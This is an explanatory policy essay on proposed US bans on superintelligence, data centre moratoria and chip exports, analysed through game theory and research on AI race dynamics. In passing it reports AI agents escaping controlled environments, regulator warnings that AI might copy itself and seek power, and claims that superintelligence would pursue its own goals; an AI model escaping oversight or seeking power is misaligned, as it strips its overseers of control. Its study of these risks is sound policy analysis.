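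To buy American chips, a country would need safeguards comparable to those that would end the moratorium, but not a moratorium of its own. A country that approved AI products before release, shared the gains with workers and protected communities near data centres could buy the chips and build as many data centres as it liked. Even a country that had stopped all advanced AI development could not buy them if it lacked those labour and environmental rules. This would be the wrong test if the aim were to get China to slow down.

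China would also find the test hard to pass. The only legal trade unions there belong to a state-run federation, and the bill requires union jobs with strong labour standards and the power for communities to reject a data centre. The bill does not define "comparable", so a flexible Secretary of Commerce could accept a country with strict product approval and little else. However, the bill contains no waiver, so the government could not offer chips in exchange for something outside the list, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. It also refers only to statutes and regulations, so a treaty in which China promised to limit its AI development would not be enough until China had put comparable rules into its own law.

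As in Schelling's legislature example, American officials could truthfully tell China that they had no power to sell it the hardware on easier terms. The clause might help them hold to that position, but their demand would concern labour, electricity prices and product safety as much as AI.

Section 4's export prohibition would take effect immediately, before the United States had the laws described in section 3(b), so the Secretary would have to compare foreign laws with a list of aims. Few countries, if any, could meet that standard at once, and American allies would lose access to the hardware along with China. The prohibition also has no end date, so if Congress later passed the safeguards and ended the moratorium, it would still apply to countries without comparable laws.

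The table compares the four measures in the two bills.

| Measure | What it forbids | What ends it | Does a rival's conduct matter? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | Only a new act of Congress | No such clause reported | In committee |
| Pause (same bills) | Training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above 10²⁵ operations, and deploying unreleased ones | A fully staffed department and its safety rules | No such clause reported | In committee |
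| Data centre moratorium (S. 4214, section 3) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Safeguard laws that expressly end it, or repeal | No | Introduced and sent to committee in March; not law |
| Export prohibition (S. 4214, section 4) | Exporting computing hardware for AI | For each country, adopting comparable laws; otherwise repeal | Yes, but only its laws, not its pace of development | Introduced and sent to committee in March; not law |

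### Prospects in Congress

None of these measures is close to becoming law. The Senate sent both of Sanders's bills to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar introduced the House version of the superintelligence ban on 24 September, and the House sent it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer.

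The November midterms may have improved the odds. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the bill, then called for the pause, tighter regulation and the ban to top the Democratic agenda from the first day. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the superintelligence ban when the new Congress meets.

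Even with majorities in both chambers, the sponsors would need a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto by President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, unless he signed the bill. Democrats also want different things, as the range of proposals from their possible presidential candidates shows. The elections are a poor guide to public support for a ban on superintelligence. According to figures from Tom's Hardware that Landes cites, about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with new restrictions. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and pressure on infrastructure. Those concerns match several of the conditions in S. 4214, and a Chinese promise to slow down would not satisfy any of them.

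### The two governments' positions

The Trump administration opposes slowing down AI. Trump said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the 29th he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 includes measures on national security risks but rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The superintelligence bill would require such licensing.

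The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. He also announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. Some members of his party want more than this. Earlier in September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked the chamber's leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight after AI agents escaped from controlled environments.

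Washington and Beijing have nevertheless agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). US officials have begun to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose. The Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term.

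An incident channel helps two governments warn each other and avoid misunderstandings, but it does not commit either to slowing AI development. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November, the month of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. An American negotiator there would have had no domestic ban to cite, only bills that the president opposed.

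## Does a ban on one's own AI development change a rival's best choice?

The permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose would stay in force whatever China did. It could change what China does only if China would rather pause alongside the United States than race ahead of it. Game theorists study such choices with two-by-two games, in which two players each choose between two options. Numbers called payoffs show how much each player values each of the four possible results.

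### One ban in three games

In the games below, A is a state considering a ban on dangerous AI development, and B is its rival. Each can pause or race. The payoffs are illustrative and the same for both states.

| What a state gets if | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races and the other pauses | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| It pauses and the other races | 0 | 0 | 1 |
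| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A binds itself to pause, and B sees this before it chooses. B can then only join the pause or race alone. In the assurance game, B gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so it pauses. Without the ban, two states that distrusted each other might both have raced, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing too and 0 by pausing.

If A bans its own AI development in the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing, so it races. A gets 0, instead of the 1 it would have got if both had raced. In chicken, B also races and gets 5, while A gets 1. The ban is the same in each game, and only B's preferences differ. Schelling's one-sided promise also depended on the other player having no wish to cheat once reassured.

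Researchers do not agree on which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for races to build more capable systems, chicken for brinkmanship, and the stag hunt (another name for the assurance game) for the adoption of safe practices. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons does best if he speeds up while his rival holds back, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If he thought his own drones were too dangerous to build even with a clear lead, the talks would be an assurance game.

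### Binding oneself to a rule

A could instead bind itself to the rule "we pause only if you pause". In the prisoner's dilemma, B can no longer race alone, because A would race in reply. B now gets 4 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it pauses, and A gets 4 as well.

The next table shows what A gets from three commitments, assuming that B sees and believes them.

| A binds itself to | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
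|---|---|---|---|
| Pause whatever B does | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Race whatever B does | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pause only if B pauses | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In chicken, A does best by binding itself to race. B then gets 1 by pausing and 0 by racing, so it gives way, as a driver must when the oncoming car can no longer stop. This is dangerous because if B has bound itself to race too, both get 0, the worst result in the game. Schelling also warned that anyone who commits to a threat must allow for the chance that the other side will fail to heed it by mistake.

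A needs to bind itself only to the parts of the rule, the promise or the threat, that it would later want to break:

- In the assurance game, A would want to keep both parts, so it only has to make its intentions clear.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, A would carry out the threat willingly, since racing gives it 1 and pausing gives it 0. But once B has paused, A could get 5 by racing, so B needs a reason to trust the promise.
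- In chicken, A would want to break both parts. It would rather race if B pauses, and rather pause if B races.

A domestic ban could therefore be useful in the prisoner's dilemma as the promise half of the rule. A law that forbids American companies to race while China pauses would reassure China on the point it has most reason to doubt. But if the law also forbids them to race when China races, the United States can no longer threaten to do so.

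The rule also requires A to notice when B races. B gets 5 if A fails to notice and 1 if A notices and resumes, so B does worse on average by racing if A would notice more than a quarter of the time. If racing alone were worth 50 to B, A would have to notice about 94 percent of the time. A also has to be able to resume before B's lead becomes decisive.

Two states could each adopt the rule and both keep racing, each waiting for the other to stop. One of them has to stop first, or they have to stop together.

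The rule fails if the rival would rather race together than pause together, because a threat to race would not deter it. Game theorists call this deadlock. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, each player gets 1 per round if both develop AI safely and 2 if both develop it unsafely. If only one develops it unsafely, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

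The risk of losing everything changes this over the whole game. Two players who are always safe each expect a payoff of 59, and two who are always unsafe each expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the accumulated risk that a reckless player loses everything. Mutual safety is better only if p is above about 13 percent. A government that estimated p at 5 percent would refuse a mutual pause in this game even if it trusted its rival completely.

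### Why racing alone might be a bad prize

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman reason that if both beliefs are true, a state that races gives a nuclear-armed rival cause to attack its data centres before it finishes. The state also risks losing control of a system stronger than its own armed forces. Even if it keeps control, the few people running the system could overthrow the state's constitution.

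In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table matches this description only if one reads the second player's payoff first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the assurance game above, it would need at least an even chance. A believable ban gives the rival far more confidence than either case requires.

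Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would rationally race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the government thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, it will build. A Chinese ban that reduced the 20 percent to below 10 would reverse that decision. By the same reasoning, an American ban would change China's decision only if it made China think American superintelligence was less likely than losing control of its own.

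They doubt that any realistic commitment could make a state hold back while its rival raced, because the state's survival would be at stake. They put more trust in verification, which lets each state see whether the other is racing but does not change what either wants. Their doubt applies most strongly to an unconditional ban, since only such a ban requires a state to hold back even if its rival races.

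### Roussel and colleagues' model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate the payoffs from a few underlying quantities. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

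The model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. It uses four variables:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is the harm that a catastrophe would do to both states. The value of winning safely is 1, so a cost of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
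- Technological uncertainty determines how far the better-placed state can count on winning.

A state that wins after racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median estimate for human extinction is often nearer 5 percent.

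Racing also makes a state faster. If the two states are equal and uncertainty is low (0.1), each wins half the time when both do the same thing, but a state that races alone wins about 82 percent of the time. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a catastrophe gives each state −1. If both race, each has a 0.5 × 0.85 chance of winning safely and a 0.15 chance of suffering a catastrophe, so its average payoff is 0.425 − 0.15, or about 0.28.

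The table gives the payoffs for equal states at three costs of catastrophe, worked out from the paper's formula.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

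The same two states, with the same technology, can be in any of these situations depending on how much they fear losing control. Chicken does not occur with these settings, because a state that would pause against a rival that races would also pause against one that pauses.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible outcomes four strategic worlds. The effect of a unilateral ban is different in each.

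In safe harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that each would pause whatever the other did. A ban therefore changes neither state's choice. The last row of the table is an example.

In the trust case, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise. A ban is useful because it removes the rival's doubt about whether the state that adopts it will pause. In the middle row, it would raise both states' payoffs from −0.03 to 0.50.

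In subversion, the frontrunner prefers to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard races because the frontrunner has slowed down. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both sides make the same choice, and a catastrophe costs 2. By racing against a pausing frontrunner, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. When the laggard races, the frontrunner gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. The laggard would therefore race against a frontrunner bound by a ban, but it would also race against one that paused without a ban.

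In preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. A state that bans AI development alone loses heavily. In the first row, its payoff falls from 0.28 to 0.06. The ban does lower the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12, because the pausing state still wins some of the time and does so safely.

The rule "we pause only if you pause" would work in all four worlds if the rival believed it. When both race, neither improves its chance of winning and both face the added risk of catastrophe, so both always prefer a mutual pause. In the subversion example, a laggard that expected the frontrunner to race in reply would get 0.12 from pausing and −0.20 from racing, so it would pause, and the frontrunner would get 0.88. But the frontrunner would not want to carry out the threat if the laggard raced, so it would have to bind itself in advance to do so. An unconditional ban instead binds the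 frontrunner to pause even if the laggard races.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues mapped these worlds for three combinations of winner's advantage and uncertainty, keeping the risk of racing at 15 percent. Their formulas also give results for other values. The table shows how high the cost of catastrophe must be before a state pauses, assuming all states are equal. A unilateral ban is useful when the cost lies between the two numbers, because the rival races anyway below the lower number and pauses anyway above the higher one.

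| Assumptions | Pauses if its rivals pause | Pauses even if its rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, winner takes all, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% risk, but racing is as fast as at 15% | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Three equal states | 2.5 | 12.2 |

In the formulas, a more reckless racer is also faster, so lowering the risk from 15 to 5 percent makes racing both safer and less rewarding. If a race at 5 percent risk were as fast as one at 15 percent, a state would pause alongside its rival only if it thought catastrophe was almost seven times as bad as victory was good. People who think the danger is small should therefore expect a ban to fail more often than the published maps suggest.

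Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but their formulas leave out the possibility that neither state can. One of the two always wins, and uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict. Racing then gives less of an advantage, which is why pausing becomes attractive at a lower cost.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger winner's advantage makes a state readier to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage makes racing unwise. They disagree because the model lets the winner's advantage and the harm from a catastrophe vary separately, while Katzke and Futerman think the two rise together, since a system powerful enough to defeat every army is also the most dangerous one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman also include the risk of war, which the model leaves out. If they are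 right, a larger winner's advantage pushes states both towards the trust world and away from it.

The last row of the table extends the formula to three states, which Roussel and colleagues left for future work. The cost at which a state joins a pause rises from 1.6 to 2.5, and with five equal states it would be 3.1. These numbers are consistent with Roussel and colleagues' expectation that more players would make a pause less stable. The problem is worse if a third state will race regardless, because an American ban could not then offer China a world in which nobody is racing, even if China trusted the United States entirely.

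The model also treats a pause as a slower and safer kind of development. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and a state that pauses alone wins 18 percent of the time if the two are equal. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, so the United States would never win. The formulas imply that China, with no competitor left, would then do best to develop superintelligence slowly and safely. The United States would avoid the catastrophe but lose the whole prize, for a payoff of 0. That is worse than a mutual race if the loss from a catastrophe is 1 and slightly better if it is 3. This reasoning assumes there are only two states, since a third competitor close behind would give China a reason to hurry again.

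Finally, the model assumes that both states consider catastrophe equally bad. Suppose two equal states disagree, and one rates the harm at 10 while the other rates it at 1. The fearful state pauses and the other races, whatever the rival does. A ban by the fearful state would change neither choice. That state would do more good by convincing its rival of the danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger. They cite open letters by researchers, polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks (signed by 28 countries), and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, but the effect of an American ban would depend on what Chinese leaders believe. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but the declaration required little of its signatories.

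Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They urge the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, American restraint could keep China from starting a race out of fear. Dung also co-wrote the paper on the four worlds, so the two papers are not independent opinions. Critics of a ban point to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for reaching superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plan does not establish what the Chinese government wants, though the government could adopt it.

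Rendall and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that governments can tell which game they are in. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction, so they would act as if catastrophe were a minor harm. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. The United States could think it was in the trust world while China acted as if it were in preemption.

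### Demands, restraint and responses

The buyer in Schelling's house sale bound himself to a demand by arranging a penalty for paying more. A state that bans its own AI development instead binds itself to restraint, which may be what its rival wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's ban raises B's payoff from 1, when both race, to 5, when B races alone. A has made a concession that is hard to withdraw, which critics call giving it away for nothing.

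An unconditional ban on a state's own AI development can remove its rival's reason to sign a later treaty. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, two treaties could end the race. One has strict inspections and is worth 4 to A and 2 to B. The other has weak inspections and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Without a treaty, both states race and get 1 each, so each would accept either treaty. If A's legislature passes a law against signing the weak treaty, B has to choose between 2 and 1, so it accepts the strict treaty. If A has instead banned its own AI development unconditionally, B gets 5 by racing alone and has no reason to sign either treaty.

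A state can still use a domestic law as Schelling's kind of tactic by limiting what its negotiators may accept, as with the law against weak inspections, or what they may discuss. Schelling noted that the second kind of limit can protect negotiators. If they may talk only about tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side cannot easily pressure them by threatening a tariff on something else. In the same way, Congress could forbid American negotiators to discuss chip exports, so that China could not demand chips in return for pausing. But then the negotiators couldn't offer chips in return for inspections either.

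The other way is to fix a response in advance. Schelling advised tying a threat to visible acts and leaving little room for judgment about whether to carry it out. He gave the example of American aid to Europe in 1950, when the agency in charge announced that countries with sound policies would get more money and others less, but had not set the basic amounts. The plan was not convincing because nobody could have checked afterwards whether the agency had rewarded or punished anyone. A law that let American development resume "if China pursues superintelligence" would have a similar weakness. The threat would be easier to believe if the law named an observable event, such as a training run above a stated size or a refusal to admit inspectors.

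Schelling also suggested dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does, each may fear that the other will cheat. If they give a little at a time, neither risks more than one small payment. A state could apply this to AI by stopping its largest training runs for three months and extending the stop only if its rival did the same. It would be moving first, but it would lose at most three months if the rival kept racing.

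## Is banning first a concession given away for free?

Sanders and Casar want the United States to ban superintelligence before China has agreed to anything. Their critics think this would hand China an advantage and get nothing back. Sanders and Casar think it would help bring about a treaty.

### The case for going first

At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Casar argued for moving first partly because American guardrails would "show China that we're serious about getting to a deal", according to MeriTalk. He also wants an enforceable and verifiable treaty, but he told another audience that month that the United States should not wait for one before acting, according to Common Dreams (2026).

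This argument assumes an assurance game, in which China would pause if it trusted the United States to pause too. Casar may hold an even stronger view, because he compared the race to a car speeding towards a cliff, which the winner goes over. If China also believed that winning would be disastrous, it would gain nothing by racing on after the United States had stopped. His wish for an enforceable treaty suggests he is not sure China believes this.

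Some evidence suggests that Beijing doubts American sincerity. Shortly before the two governments were due to talk in September, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers read as a list of Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), one condition was that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The broadcaster asked whether Washington should investigate those companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

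That is much less than a ban, and the Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done most of it. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. The Trump administration has also restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI under a licensing system whose rules it keeps secret. Secret rules can't reassure China, so a public law would send a clearer signal. Publishing the existing rules would provide some of the same reassurance while giving up much less.

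Casar's second argument, which doesn't depend on what China believes, is that a pause on the most advanced American work would slow China down too, because Chinese companies train their models on American ones. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

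If Chinese companies can only follow American ones, an American ban would lower what they could gain by racing. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, B got 5 by racing while A paused. If B could not get far beyond the point where A had stopped, racing alone might be worth less to it than the 4 it would get from a mutual pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. *America First*, an essay on Substack, points out that some people who fear China will overtake the United States also say that China's progress comes from copying American models.

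But Chinese developers do research of their own, and nobody knows how far they would get without newer American models to learn from. They could also keep copying the models already on the market. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, but expects that if the leading country stopped alone, the second-place country would catch up and carry on. If so, an American pause would delay China for a while, and the United States would lose its lead.

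### The case against

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said at the same conference as Casar that it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to admire its altruism and do the same. His objection assumes a prisoner's dilemma, where a state that matches its rival's restraint passes up a gain. In an assurance game, China would pause out of self-interest rather than altruism.

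Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, made a similar objection on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He said that China would not stop because the United States did, and that a decisive Chinese lead would harm American security without removing the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026). Some Democrats agree. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) answered Sanders's earlier call for a data centre moratorium by warning fellow Democrats in Congress that slowing down would let China write the rules.

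The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, has published several criticisms of a pause. In one, AEI complained that supporters of a unilateral halt fail to consider how it might erode the existing advantages of the United States and other democracies. Two of its September 2026 articles approach the question differently. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wanted the industry's leaders to look for their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Hal Brands, in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), accepted that the United States could slow down, but wanted it to get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. That condition makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where a pause is worth having only if the other side joins it.

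President Trump rejects a pause for a different reason. He has called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" and said that restrictions would benefit China. When a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead and that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article hostile to him. Someone who sees little danger and expects to win would rather race than pause together. This preference makes the game deadlock, which is not one of the three games, and no Chinese promise could make a pause attractive to Trump.

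Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left more room for a deal. He said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A state in a prisoner's dilemma would reason this way, but so would a distrustful state in an assurance game. If Chinese officials say the same about the Americans, both countries may be racing only because each expects the other to, and Casar's first argument would then be strongest. Senator Ted Cruz, by contrast, said that if killer robots are inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese, which rules out a mutual pause.

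Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the premise that China would keep going if America slowed down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called this belief one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. His confidence is no better evidence about Chinese intentions than Guthrie's.

### Losing the race or losing a bargaining chip

Guthrie, Castro and Liccardo object that a ban would lose the AI race. Supporters of export controls on chips more often object that a ban would give up bargaining power. They argue that China will agree to a mutual pause only if it expects to lose the race otherwise, so the United States should give up its lead and its controls only as part of a treaty.

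The argument assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side gains leverage by making the race worse for its rival. In the previous section's version, B got 1 if both sides raced, so it would refuse any treaty worth less than that. If export controls cut B's payoff from a race to 0, B would accept stricter terms. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include extending the American lead to gain time for managing the risks and to increase American leverage. ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a domestic ban on building data centres as "unilateral disarmament".

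The two complaints are hard to reconcile. If China would never stop, as Castro assumes, then an American ban would give up the lead but would not waste a chance to trade it for a Chinese halt. If China would stop in return for American restraint, then a deal is possible and the dispute is only about who moves first. A critic can hold both views only by supposing that China would trade some other concession for American restraint.

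Opponents of export controls reply that a deal requires trust as well as leverage. They think the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, and that each new control reduces trust, which is scarcer. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KNBA that if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting China's access to advanced chips, Beijing will wonder what that cooperation amounts to.

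### Does China want American restraint?

A ban is a concession only if China values it. Chinese officials seem to fear American AI. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote on 13 September that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China's internet regulator has warned since 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The Center for American Progress suggests the Communist Party trusts its own companies to stay under control and worries more about an American company releasing a dangerous model under pressure from investors.

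American restraint would address part of that fear. The Sanders and Casar bill would also forbid systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, including the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). It would apparently allow models that companies have already released to stay in use. Chen responded to the danger by calling for China to strengthen its own AI security. His article is evidence that China is afraid, but not that China would trade anything to reduce that fear.

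NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank, explains China's interest in AI arms control more cynically. It argues that China wants a treaty because it is behind in several critical areas and expects Americans to obey the rules while it breaks them. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a rival that intends to cheat. If NIPP is right, China would value an American ban highly, but its promises in return would be worth little without inspections. By banning first, the United States would then be giving up something it could not have traded for much.

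### What would China have paid?

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, gives three conditions, taken from political scientist William Norris, under which a state can get what it wants through economic pressure. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade judges that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of them. China responded to the controls by pursuing self-sufficiency, and it restricted exports of rare earth minerals, of which it controls about 70 percent of the world's supply.

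The third condition also applies to an offer of restraint. In exchange for an American pause, China might offer joint testing or limits on a few dangerous capabilities, both of which Andrade thinks are within reach. It is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in a technology it considers essential to its security. So by adopting a ban first, the United States might lose the chance to obtain some modest Chinese promises, but probably not Chinese consent to an American lead.

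An administration that will not pause on any terms also cannot trade its ability to race for anything, so a ban under Trump would not forfeit a concession that the US was about to get. But a president willing to sign a ban would probably also be willing to offer China a mutual pause. The objection that banning first gives something away for free is most serious in that case, because the president would have a real choice about which to do first.

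### Is racing worth anything to a state that fears it?

Casar's image of the cliff raises a harder problem for the bargaining-chip argument. A state that expects disaster from superintelligence, but threatens to build it unless its rival stops, resembles the man in Schelling's example who threatens to stab himself on the porch. The threat may work, but only if the rival believes it, and the rival may not believe a state that, like a driver in chicken, fears a collision more than giving way. Trump could convincingly threaten to build superintelligence because he calls the danger a hoax, but he doesn't want to trade it away. Sanders and Casar would gladly trade it away, but China would have reason to doubt that they would ever build it.

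Even so, the threat can be valuable to a frightened state. Roussel and colleagues model a case in which two equal states disagree about the danger. Suppose the United States rates the harm of a catastrophe at 10 and China rates it at 1. The first three rows below follow from that model, and the last adds a permanent American ban.

| Result | United States gets | China gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
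| Only China races | −1.04 | 0.57 |
| Both race | −1.08 | 0.28 |
| The United States bans superintelligence for good, and China builds it slowly | 0 | 1 |

If China raced, the United States would lose only 0.04 more by racing as well, because China's racing already exposes it to most of the danger. China prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, so it would pause if it believed the United States would race in reply. The United States would then get 0.50 instead of −1.04.

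A permanent ban would give up that threat and leave the United States with the 0 in the last row. If a failed threat leads to a mutual race, the United States does better with the threat than with the ban only if the threat has more than about a 68 percent chance of working.

Critics and supporters of a ban could both object to the last row. Many Americans would rate a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence much worse than 0. Many supporters of a ban doubt that anyone can build superintelligence safely, even slowly. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives and would not be tools people could use. If he is right, neither country could win by building one, and the game is at least an assurance game. But an American ban would persuade China to stop only if China agreed with him.

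### What the United States would still hold

A ban on building superintelligence would give up one bargaining chip, the ability to race, but the United States would have others:

- It could still sell or withhold chips. American companies design most AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. CNAS (2026) recommends that Washington look to chip-making equipment for lasting leverage. This lever weakens as China builds its own industry. A ban might also weaken it at home, because chipmakers that lost American customers would have more reason to lobby for sales to China.
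- It could open or close its market to Chinese AI. Center for American Progress notes that the Trump administration's licensing system exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they face fewer restrictions than American models do. Closing the market would be hard to enforce, since people can copy the files freely.
- It could trade inspection rights. A ban would tell China what American companies may do, but not what they are doing. Washington could let Chinese inspectors into its data centres if China let American inspectors into its own.
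- It could threaten to resume. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A ban on training would leave most of those machines in place, although the threat would fade if China caught up before Congress acted.

Supporters of export controls therefore have less to fear from a ban than their argument suggests. Casar himself said that export controls would further slow dangerous development in other countries. The United States would give up its lead in models but keep much of its lead in hardware. Whether that leaves it with enough bargaining power depends on how much China wants American chips, which is hard to judge because China is trying to become self-sufficient.

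### Halting on conditions

Several people who want a slowdown would make it conditional. According to the data centre bill's findings, Hassabis would support a pause only if others paused too. Amodei would combine a slowdown with continued pressure on China. In his essay of 12 September, he called for developers to pace their progress and said that doing so globally would require China's cooperation. But he also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, arguing that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger".

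Both positions fit a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's version also shows a drawback of combining a slowdown with pressure: Beijing treated the slowdown as a pretext for the controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, KNBA reported.

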